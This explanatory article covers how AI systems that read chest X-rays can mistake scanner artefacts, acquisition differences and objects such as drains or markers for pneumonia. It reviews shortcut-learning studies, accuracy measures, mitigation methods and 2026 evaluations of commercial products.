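# How AI that misreads scanner artefacts affects clinicians' accuracy in detecting pneumonia

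## What does an AI system see in a chest X-ray, and what is a scanner artefact?

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat picture of the shadows that the ribs, heart and lungs cast when X-rays pass through the body. Doctors commonly order one first when they suspect pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue. Over the past decade, developers have trained AI systems to read these pictures and give clinicians a score or a marked-up copy. These systems work from pixel values, which depend on the X-ray machine, the patient's position and the processing software as well as the patient's lungs. If a system mistakes the effect of one of these other factors for a sign of disease, the clinician gets wrong advice.

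### How pneumonia looks, and what looks like it

Air lets X-rays through, so healthy lung looks nearly black. Infection fills the air sacs with fluid and cells, which absorb more of the beam, so the affected area looks grey or white. Radiologists call such a patch an infiltrate, or a consolidation if no air remains in it. The review *Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes three patterns: one patch that may fill a whole lobe, several scattered patches, and local or widespread changes in the tissue between the air sacs. It also notes that an early X-ray can look normal, for instance in patients who are dehydrated or have weak immune systems.

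Anything else that replaces air with denser material also whitens the lung. In heart failure, pressure backs up into the lung's vessels and fluid leaks out of them (pulmonary oedema). The textbook film shows a large heart, fluid around both lungs and a "bat-wing" consolidation, and *Comparison of Chest X-rays findings in COVID-19 suspected and confirmed cases* lists these among the signs that distinguish heart failure from COVID-19 pneumonia. But Black (2016) points out in *Non-infectious mimics of community-acquired pneumonia* that oedema can appear as a single local infiltrate in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a faulty heart valve, because blood no longer flows evenly through their lungs. Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) whitens because the air has left and the tissue has folded together. Radiologists look for signs of lost volume, such as a raised diaphragm, but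 a small collapse at the base of the lung may not show any.

Doctors diagnose pneumonia from more than the X-ray. They look for symptoms and signs such as fever, a new cough, breathlessness and crackles through the stethoscope. An infiltrate on the radiograph then usually convinces them, but fairly often they are wrong. According to Black, 5–17% of patients admitted with community-acquired pneumonia may really have a non-infectious condition. Blood tests for infection help only partly, since many of the conditions that mimic pneumonia raise the same markers, and some patients have pneumonia and heart failure at once. Because early antibiotics improve outcomes, doctors tend to treat first and reconsider if the patient fails to improve. A model that receives only the image lacks information from symptoms, blood tests and a reassessment three days later.

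### One image, from tube to score

The X-ray tube fires for a fraction of a second. A patient who breathes or shifts during that time blurs the image, because each point of the detector records an average of everything that passes over it during the exposure. Studies often exclude very blurred films. *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality*, a study at 35 Indian centres, excluded those with excessive motion, so its results don't show how the software would have handled them.

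The patient's position also affects the image. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters through the back. For someone too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine to the bedside and slide a detector behind the patient's back, so the beam travels from front to back. The heart is then further from the detector and casts a larger shadow, and if the patient cannot take a full breath, the lung bases look crowded and whiter. Both effects make the image look more like heart failure or pneumonia without any change in the lungs. These films are common. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, tested a model on 430 patients with suspected pneumonia in Switzerland and France, and about 60% of the radiographs came from people confined to bed.

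Exposure can also go wrong. When too little radiation reaches the detector, the signal is weak relative to the background noise and the image looks grainy. Digital systems adjust brightness automatically, so an under-exposed image may not look pale as it would on film. Most machines record an exposure index, a number that indicates how much radiation reached the detector.

The anti-scatter grid sits between the patient and the detector. It is a screen of thin absorbing strips that stops stray X-rays from fogging the image, but the strips also cast shadows. To correct for these shadows, technicians calibrate the detector by exposing it with the grid in place and no patient. The software stores the unevenness and corrects later images for it. Carver, Willis and colleagues (2018), in *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, report that when this correction was wrong at a Texas cancer hospital, grid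 lines stood out across the chest and white rims appeared along the skin and bones.

The detector turns X-rays into numbers. In the flat-panel type that *Diagnostic imaging costs before and after digital tomosynthesis implementation in patient management* describes, a layer of caesium iodide converts X-rays to light, photodiodes convert the light to electrical signals, and the electronics assign each signal one of 16,384 grey levels. Failed detector elements leave bright or dark dots, and a strong exposure can leave a ghost image in the next patient's X-ray. Older systems store the image on a plate that a laser reads afterwards, so dust, scratches and human error can also cause artefacts. Upstate Medical University's *Digital Radiography Image Artifacts* shows a chest film in which the cassette's plastic structure appears over the anatomy because someone had put the cassette in back to front.

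Processing software then turns the raw image into the one that clinicians look at. Smoothing filters average neighbouring pixels to suppress grain, which also removes some fine texture. Unsharp masking, a common sharpening filter, blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original, and adds a multiple of the difference back to the original.

sharpened = original + k × (original − blurred copy)

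The difference is large at edges and close to zero elsewhere, so edges gain contrast. If k is too large, they overshoot into bright or dark rims. *Hardware and software artifacts in storage phosphor radiography* (1991) warned that faults in equipment and processing, including unsharp masking, could imitate calcium deposits and pneumothorax (air trapped between lung and chest wall) and could hide faint, ill-defined lesions. Its abstract does not mention false pneumonia, but it is reasonable to infer from how filters work that they could create the appearance of an infiltrate or erase a real one.

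The finished image goes to the hospital's picture archive, which can forward it automatically to the AI product. The model receives a smaller picture than the one on the radiologist's screen. Hofmeister and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 512 by 512 pixels and rescaled the grey values to run from −1 to 1. A flat panel 41 centimetres wide with pixels of 0.2 millimetres has about 2,050 pixels along each side, so each pixel of the smaller image represents about 16 of the original. Depending on the method of shrinking, faint grid lines may average out or turn into a coarser pattern, as fine stripes do on a television screen.

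The model passes the image through layers of small numerical filters and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the filters' values so that this number is high for radiographs labelled "pneumonia" and low for the rest. No step in this procedure identifies which pixels are lung. The clinician sees the number as a percentage, or as a yes or no depending on whether it exceeds a threshold, often with a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that most affected the output.

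### Faults, ordinary differences and real objects

The word "artefact" is used too broadly in this literature. *Run length encoding based wavelet features for COVID-19 detection in X-rays* defines it as something that appears on a radiograph but is not really present, owing to a fault in the imaging chain. The paper then counts monitor wires and clothing among the causes, although a wire on the chest is really present. Explaining why a model went wrong requires separating three things that the word covers.

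True artefacts, such as dead pixels, ghost images, grid lines and sharpening rims, are caused by a fault. *ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024), a guideline from medical physicists in Australia and New Zealand, recommends that hospitals check for them every month on a test image with no patient in it.

Acceptable images can also differ systematically because of how they were acquired. Two hospitals may use X-ray machines from different manufacturers, or one may see sicker patients and take more films at the bedside. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) compared radiographs from different manufacturers and found that the statistics of their pixel values differed. Applying the look-up table, which converts stored values into display brightness, narrowed the gap. Viewing software normally applies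 it before a doctor sees the film. If a research team skips this step, its model receives images with manufacturer-specific differences that doctors don't see.

Tubes, pacemakers, skin folds, side markers (the metal L or R that shows left from right) and printed text belong to neither group. They were either in front of the detector or added on purpose, and the image records them correctly. A few cases involve both a real object and an artefact. *Electromagnetic Interference Artifacts in Digital Radiography Caused by Left Ventricular Assist Devices* (Lu, Little and colleagues, 2016) traced repeating lines on chest films to implanted heart pumps that disturb the detector electrically.

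For AI, a scanner artefact is any feature of the image that comes from the equipment, exposure or processing rather than the patient's body. This includes faults and the traces of ordinary differences in any of these, but excludes tubes and markers. A model can use all three kinds of feature as shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the diagnosis in the training images but are not signs of the disease.

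Clinicians can see most of the real objects and usually recognise them, though beginners mistake the edge of a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. They can also see gross faults and can generally tell a bedside film from a standing one. Faint faults are harder to see. *Evaluation of a quality control phantom for digital chest radiography* reports a slightly dark band across the clinical images from one plate reader, which normal anatomy often masked. The cause became clear only on images of a test object with sharp mesh lines.

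In the Texas case, the grid lines and white rims appeared in August 2014, days after engineers replaced the detector, but no radiologist complained until 1 June 2015. By then the unit had produced 421 chest examinations, and it had passed the manufacturer's weekly test throughout. When Carver and colleagues later ran software over a sample of the films, its measure of noise in the lung area had risen from 55.5 to 80.8 on the program's own scale. A simple alarm on that measure would have gone off on 20 August 2014. They conclude that software is more sensitive to such changes than trained radiologists are. That may be true, but radiologists may well have noticed the grid lines without filing a complaint, and the study did not check whether any diagnosis suffered. In another test, however, the quality-control tool of Selby and colleagues caught only 34% of poor-quality images, mainly because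 it missed scratches and missing pixels that a human annotator had marked.

AI models can pick up information in a chest X-ray that people cannot see. The models in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* could identify patients' race from chest X-rays, which clinicians cannot do. According to TechTarget, they could still do it after the researchers had filtered some images so heavily that the researchers themselves would not have known what they were looking at. Race is not a scanner artefact, but the X-ray machine seems to contribute to the result. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken affects how AI recognises race. A doctor who checks an AI reading against the film cannot see such a cue.

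### Counting right and wrong answers

Studies decide whether a reading is wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, which is the method used to determine the correct diagnosis. In an invented example, 100 patients have a chest X-ray, 40 of them have pneumonia according to the reference standard, and an AI system reads all the X-rays.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
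| AI flags pneumonia | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| AI does not flag it | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system does not flag, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of all judgements that agree with the reference standard, here 32 plus 45 out of 100, or 77%. If a badly calibrated detector pushes the scores of ten of the 45 correctly cleared patients over the threshold, specificity falls to 58% and accuracy to 67%, while sensitivity stays at 80%.

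Accuracy depends heavily on who is in the sample. In the Swiss half of the study by Hofmeister and colleagues, 133 of 200 patients had pneumonia, so a doctor who diagnosed it in everyone would have been right 66.5% of the time. The emergency physicians, who knew the patients' symptoms when they read the films, were right 64.0% of the time. Their sensitivity was 76.7% and their specificity only 38.8%, so they diagnosed pneumonia in most of the patients who did not have it.

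The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 40 sick and 60 healthy patients in the table make 2,400 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model orders 2,040 of them correctly. Because only the order of the scores matters, a fault that raises every score on one machine by the same amount leaves the AUROC for that machine's images unchanged, even as healthy patients start to cross the threshold for an alarm.

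All these measures depend on the quality of the reference standard. Many studies take the radiologist's report on the same X-ray as the truth, so a model can score well by repeating radiologists' mistakes. Hofmeister and colleagues trained their model on such reports, and it reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-back images from the same collections. For the 430 patients, they used a stricter standard, the judgement of an expert panel that had the CT scans, the laboratory results and the later course of the illness. Against the panel, the AUROC was about 0.74. The team attributes the drop mainly to the better standard. But the hospitals and patients had also changed, and many of the X-rays were taken at the bedside, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how much each change contributed. Against the same panel, senior radiologists reading the X-rays were right in 71% to 76% of cases,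 about as often as the model.

None of this measures what clinicians do with the AI's advice. Researchers test that with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of images with and without AI. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, gave 18 radiologists, trainee doctors and radiographers (the staff who take the films) 125 radiographs to read, first unaided and a month later with the software's heat map beside each film. The study tested detection of pneumothorax, not pneumonia. The reference standard was the judgement of one experienced thoracic radiologist, who had access to later films, CT scans and records. Junior radiographers improved from an AUROC of 0.607 to 0.837, and board-certified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933. Everyone read the films without AI first, so some of the gain may have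 come from seeing them a second time.

The software in that study reached 0.965 on its own, so the readers mostly received good advice. An experiment on artefacts, however, must include films on which the researchers know the advice is wrong. It must also record what the same clinicians, or comparable ones, decide without the advice. Otherwise, the researchers cannot distinguish an ordinary misreading of a difficult film from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own contrary evidence.

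## How does a model come to read an artefact as pneumonia?

A model can misread an artefact as pneumonia for two reasons. If the artefact often accompanied pneumonia in the training images, the model may have learned to use it as a shortcut, which predictably raises the pneumonia score. If the artefact was absent from the training images, the model never learned how to respond to it, so the score may rise or fall. Researchers have studied shortcuts far more closely than unfamiliar artefacts, usually in research models rather than commercial products, and often for diseases other than pneumonia.

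### A rule that ignores the lungs

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays for training a model. Half come from a portable bedside machine and half from a fixed X-ray room. The bedside patients are sicker, so more of them have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Fixed room | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The rule "portable means pneumonia" flags 200 of the 225 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 89%. It does not flag 475 of the 775 without it, a specificity of 61%. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't gives 174,375 pairs. The rule ranks the patient with pneumonia higher in 95,000 pairs and lower in 7,500. The other 71,875 are ties, because both patients had the same kind of X-ray, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, although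 the rule uses no information from the lungs. In an intensive care unit where every image is portable, the rule flags every patient, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

Training finds such rules because they reduce the quantity that it minimises. For most of these models that quantity is the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

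A model that gives all 1,000 patients the average risk of 22.5% has a mean loss of 0.533. If it instead gives a risk of 40% for portable images and 5% for fixed-room images, the loss falls to 0.436. Learning to recognise a faint infiltrate would also lower the loss, but the stamped word "portable" is probably easier to learn, and the loss does not measure which of the two the model relies on.

In practice, a model probably combines the shortcut with real signs of disease. The odds of pneumonia in this hospital are 200 to 300 for portable images and 25 to 475 for the others, a ratio of 12.7. A model that has fully learned this ratio multiplies a patient's odds by 12.7 when the image is portable, so lungs that would score 5% on an image from the fixed room score 40% on a portable one.

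The higher score has some basis at this hospital, since bedside patients have pneumonia more often. But the clinician already knows that the patient is too ill to stand, and may count that fact twice if the AI score also reflects it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, raise the portable-scanner shortcut as a possibility but do not test it. They add that a model using such a cue might work at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

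### An artefact the model has never met

Hospitals replace detectors and update processing software, so a model in use will eventually receive images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this distribution shift. For example, a model trained on the Texas hospital's older films would have had no examples of the grid lines that appeared with the hospital's new detector.

The last step of a typical model shows why the effect is hard to predict. DenseNet-121, a network that many chest X-ray studies use, turns an image into 1,024 numbers, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present. The model multiplies each number (f) by a weight (w), adds up the results with a constant (b), and converts the sum into a probability:

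probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄f₁₀₂₄ + b))

Training sets the weights to fit the training images. Suppose one of the numbers tracked fine lung texture in those images, and grid lines now raise it by 2. A patient who would have scored 20% now scores 55% if that number's weight is +0.8, or 5% if it is −0.8. Real grid lines would change many of the 1,024 numbers, so a developer would have to run the model on affected images to find the net effect.

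The evidence for this route is indirect. Zech and colleagues checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. A slope of 1 on a calibration plot means that the two rise at the same rate. When they moved models between hospitals, the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, so the same predicted percentage could mean a very different actual risk at another hospital. But pneumonia was about 28 times as common in one hospital's images as in the other's, which would upset calibration even if the scanners were identical.

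Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that their COVID-19 model's AUROC fell from 0.76 on its original test images to 0.67 on images from 5,893 patients at the same institution almost a year later. The patients and the period had changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to equipment.

### Models that recognised the hospital

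The study by Zech and colleagues is the best-known demonstration of shortcuts in pneumonia detection. They collected 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Based on labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap was partly real, because most of Mount Sinai's images were bedside films of inpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

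A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. It reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so the combined figure can be higher than both of the others only if the model does especially well on pairs that span the two hospitals. In roughly three-quarters of all pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model could rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without any images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. On images from Indiana, where telling the two hospitals apart could not help, the model scored 0.815.

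A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The side markers helped but were not necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have removed the cue. They suspect the cue comes from differences in acquisition, processing or file compression, but did not isolate any of them.

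Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%). But a rule based only on the department would have an AUROC of about 0.51 on these numbers, because nearly all the films came from the wards. Identifying the machine perfectly may therefore barely help a model detect pneumonia.

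To test whether differences in pneumonia rates lead models to use the hospital as a shortcut, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the rate at each hospital varied. When the rates were equal, the model scored 0.739 on new images from these two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The gain at the two hospitals is hard to explain without the shortcut. The loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

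### Side markers and shoulders in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Every difference between the sources, including equipment, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a model of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They used 408 positive radiographs from scientific papers and websites, and negative ones from the NIH.

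The model lost half of its predictive performance when tested on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also fell sharply when a model was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and one research team. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting a Spanish image as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

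Saliency maps often highlighted the side markers, the image corners and the diaphragm. To check whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a baseline, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers changed the output significantly more. The positive images also tended to show the shoulders at the top of the frame. When the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders there, the odds rose about 700-fold. These examples show how much a shortcut can change a score, but not how often it does. Markers and patient position are also not scanner artefacts in the strict sense.

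Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. At new hospitals, DeGrave and colleagues' networks could detect whether the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's front or back. If sicker patients have front-to-back films at every hospital, a model can rely on beam direction and still pass the outside test. The team conclude that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is partly a judgement, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals but not how much of the remainder came from cues such as beam direction.

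### Creating a shortcut on purpose

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) deliberately built shortcuts into the training data, which makes cause and effect easier to see. They used radiographs from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and images to decide the diagnosis.

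In one experiment, every training patient with heart failure was 63 or older, and every training patient without it was younger. Age and heart failure were unrelated among the 111 test patients. The model's heart-failure scores identified older patients (AUROC 0.81) better than they identified patients with heart failure (AUROC 0.66). A comparison model trained on data without the skew was better at detecting heart failure, but with so few test patients the difference could have been chance (p = 0.20). The effect was much clearer for pneumonia in two large public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, where the researchers tied the diagnosis to the patient's sex. The AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert and from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR.

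Another experiment more closely resembles a scanner artefact. The team smoothed all the Michigan images with a Gaussian filter, but used slightly different strengths for patients with and without heart failure. When the two strengths were easiest for a network to tell apart, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.53, compared with 0.82 when filter strength was not linked to diagnosis. The model had learned to rely almost entirely on a small difference in processing instead of the signs of disease.

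Jabbour and colleagues then tried to prevent the shortcuts with transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task for another. They trained the network on the two public collections and then on pneumonia in the Michigan patients, whose pneumonia labels had no such skew. They then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data, so the model could only reweight patterns it had already learned. In the age experiment, this raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Training on the public collections alone raised it to 0.71 when all layers stayed adjustable and to 0.78 when only the last one did.

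The remedy worked less well in other tests. With the easily recognised filter, it raised the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.69, and most of the benefit disappeared as the researchers made the pneumonia labels depend more strongly on the filter. When the team tied the diagnosis to sex, the repaired model reached an AUROC of 0.73 for heart failure, but its scores still separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.84. The method also needs a related disease whose training data are free of the same skew. In a trial published in 2023, the same Michigan group later studied clinicians who received advice from deliberately skewed models.

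### Chest drains, and newer image-and-text models

A chest drain is a tube that lets air out of the chest of a patient with a pneumothorax. It is a real object and a sign of treatment, so a model that relies on it will do worst with patients who have not yet been treated. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUROC was 0.85 when all the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and 0.77 when none of them did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier found a wider gap in the NIH collection, 0.94 against 0.77. Neither comparison rules out that some of the difference might arise because drained pneumothoraces are easier to see.

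Newer models learn from images and text together. Contrastive language-image pre-training (CLIP) trains one network on images and another on text so that they produce similar outputs for a matching image and description. The wording of radiologists' reports might steer such a model towards the lungs, but the reports also mention tubes and drains. Selby and colleagues (2025) note that shortcut learning is not limited to particular model designs.

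*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these models, MedCLIP. The researchers left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called linear probes, at successive depths to trace how a diagnosis formed from layer to layer. They tested for pneumothorax and enlarged heart, but not pneumonia.

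For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This test set, unlike that of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, included 10,494 images labelled as having a drain but no pneumothorax. The small gap between the two scores does not show that MedCLIP makes little use of drains, because a drain cannot help separate the sick from the healthy when every image in the group has one, just as the portable cue cannot help when every image is portable.

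Pedersen and colleagues used probes to measure the model's confidence through the network, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through most of the network and diverged between groups in the last few blocks. They compared this with work by Boland and colleagues, who had planted artificial shortcuts in training images and found that a coloured square affected the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected the earlier ones. The pattern for drains resembles the pattern for the square, because both appear late in the network. But this measure of confidence ignores which side of 0.5 a prediction falls on, so it does not show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards the diagnosis or away from it.

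The team also compared images from two manufacturers' machines in PadChest, a Spanish collection. They saw no sign of a scanner shortcut for enlarged heart. For pneumothorax, the model's confidence jumped in the early layers, as it had with artificial noise. However, one manufacturer's test images included only four patients with a pneumothorax, and its images also carried an "R" marker in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the model responded to the machine's noise or to the marker.

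Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Sourget and colleagues in which six CLIP-based models all did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without, so training on text has not removed the drain shortcut. Neither study tested whether these models mistake scanner artefacts for pneumonia. MedCLIP also uses an older, convolutional image network, and Pedersen and colleagues call for the same tests on more recent designs.

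### How developers look for shortcuts

The simplest check is to compare the model's performance on images with and without the suspected cue, but someone has to label the cue first. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students mark the drains by hand for their study. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on automatic labels. They inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the software had marked as drain-free.

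Saliency maps need no such labels and can reveal a cue in one place, such as a side marker. They are less useful for grain or sharpening, which affect the whole image. If a model uses the texture of the noise inside the lungs, the map will highlight the lungs, which looks reassuring. Editing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, tests more directly whether a cue changes the output, but the researcher has to suspect the cue first.

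Another method tests the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. It cannot rule out shortcuts based on cues for which no detector has been built.

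### How developers try to prevent them

Developers can balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared. But balancing can mean discarding many images. In the invented hospital, a developer would have to discard 184 of the 200 portable images with pneumonia to match the fixed room's rate of 5%, or about 437 of the fixed room's 475 healthy images to match the portable rate of 40%. Weighting the images differently avoids discarding any, but then a few images strongly influence the model. Either way, the developer must know about the cue and have it recorded for every image.

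Adversarial training changes the model instead of the data. It penalises the network when a chosen attribute, such as the hospital, can be predicted from the network's internal values. This fails in the kind of collection that DeGrave and colleagues criticised, where all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any information that predicts the diagnosis in such a collection also predicts the source, so removing one removes the other.

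Masking everything outside the lungs removes side markers and text. Bassi and Attux did this for COVID-19, and according to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, their heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important. They still found a bias from the image collections. This fits the finding that most regions of an NIH image revealed its origin, since masking does not change the noise and processing inside the lungs.

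Radiologists can also show the model where the disease is. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) had radiologists draw boxes around the abnormalities in 34,501 radiographs. They compared a model trained on the boxes with one trained only on whether each disease was present. Pneumonia was one of nine findings, but the headline results concern fractures. On two outside collections, AUROC was 0.51 and 0.55 for the model trained without boxes, and 0.67 and 0.78 for the model trained with them. The two models also differed in network design and image size, so the boxes may not explain all of the improvement. The boxes also took a lot of work, since two radiologists had to read every image and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

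Boland and colleagues trained the middle layers of a model to imitate those of a "teacher" model trained on unbiased data. This method suits shortcuts that form in the network's early layers, as those based on image noise seem to, but it requires unbiased data to train the teacher.

Adding more training images does not reliably fix the problem. When Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals, their model learned a new shortcut, and Selby and colleagues warn that more data does not necessarily help. Selby and colleagues recommend checking images automatically before training so that developers can find and correct for imbalances. Given how many poor images their own tool missed, however, some artefacts would still reach the model.

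## How well do current systems hold up on ordinary hospital images?

In the newest tests on hospital images, commercial AI products find roughly three-quarters of patients with a visible lung opacity, but in some tests about half of their alarms are false. False alarms are more common on portable X-rays. Little is known about how bad exposures or faulty detectors affect the products' accuracy, because most tests leave such images out. Most tests also assess detection of "consolidation" or "airspace disease" (any whitening of the air-filled lung) rather than pneumonia itself.

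### Commercial products in 2026

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested the software hChestXR on chest X-rays from 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. Every patient also had a CT scan, within two days of the X-ray for conditions that change quickly. Radiologists used the CT to confirm each abnormality and then judged whether it was visible on the X-ray. The software found 133 of the 172 visible consolidations or other opacities, a sensitivity of 77%. It also raised 141 false alarms, a specificity of 82%, so slightly more than half of its alarms were wrong.

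Results varied between the four hospitals, with sensitivity from 43% to 86% and specificity from 73% to 92%. The 43% is unreliable because it must come from the hospital with only 14 cases, where the software found six. The differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), but the differences in specificity are unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Both the machines' manufacturers and the share of patients with an opacity (5% to 28%) differed between hospitals, so Basar and colleagues do not attribute the variation to any particular cause, such as scanners or portable films.

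*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed products on 1,707 X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara, again checking their results against CT. The study grouped consolidation, collapsed lung tissue and oedema together as airspace disease. The tools found 63% and 65% of the visible abnormalities when each was counted separately, with a specificity of 93% for both. Sensitivity per patient was 80% and 75%, close to the figure for hChestXR.

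Only 10% and 7% of the alarms were false when counted by patient, compared with half in Basar and colleagues' study. Much of that gap arises because disease was more common among the Ankara patients. The published rates imply that about 54% of those in this analysis had airspace disease, whereas 18% of the patients in the four-hospital study had an opacity. If hChestXR kept its sensitivity and specificity in a group where 54% had the disease, only about 17% of its alarms would be false. The Ankara study also counted oedema as airspace disease. Basar and colleagues used a stricter test of pneumonia detection, counting an alarm for consolidation as false if the patient had only oedema.

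The manufacturer's choice of setting also affects accuracy. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports results for two configurations of one detection system on the same films. The more sensitive configuration missed 4 of 139 films with lung opacities and wrongly flagged 144 of 236 films without them. The more specific one missed 10 and wrongly flagged 107. A hospital that switches from the first to the second can therefore lower its false-alarm rate from 61% to 45% on the same images.

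### Portable films and patients with several conditions

In the best-known comparison of products, a 2023 Danish study, Plesner and colleagues ran four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays from adults (median age 72) at four hospitals and compared the results with the readings of 72 radiologists. The tools' sensitivity for airspace disease ranged from 72% to 91%, about as good as the radiologists', according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023). But only 40% to 50% of the tools' alarms for airspace disease were correct.

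Airspace disease was present on 393 films and absent on 1,647, so the published ranges imply that each tool wrongly flagged between 17% and 33% of the films without it, not half of them. The radiologists had an advantage partly because in everyday practice they also know the patient's history and can look at earlier images.

Specificity for airspace disease was lowest, meaning false alarms were most likely, on front-to-back films, the kind that portable machines take, and on films that showed four or more abnormalities. In one published example, all four tools marked a 71-year-old man's lung scarring as airspace disease. In another patient, all four marked a skin fold as a pneumothorax. The radiologists had read both films correctly.

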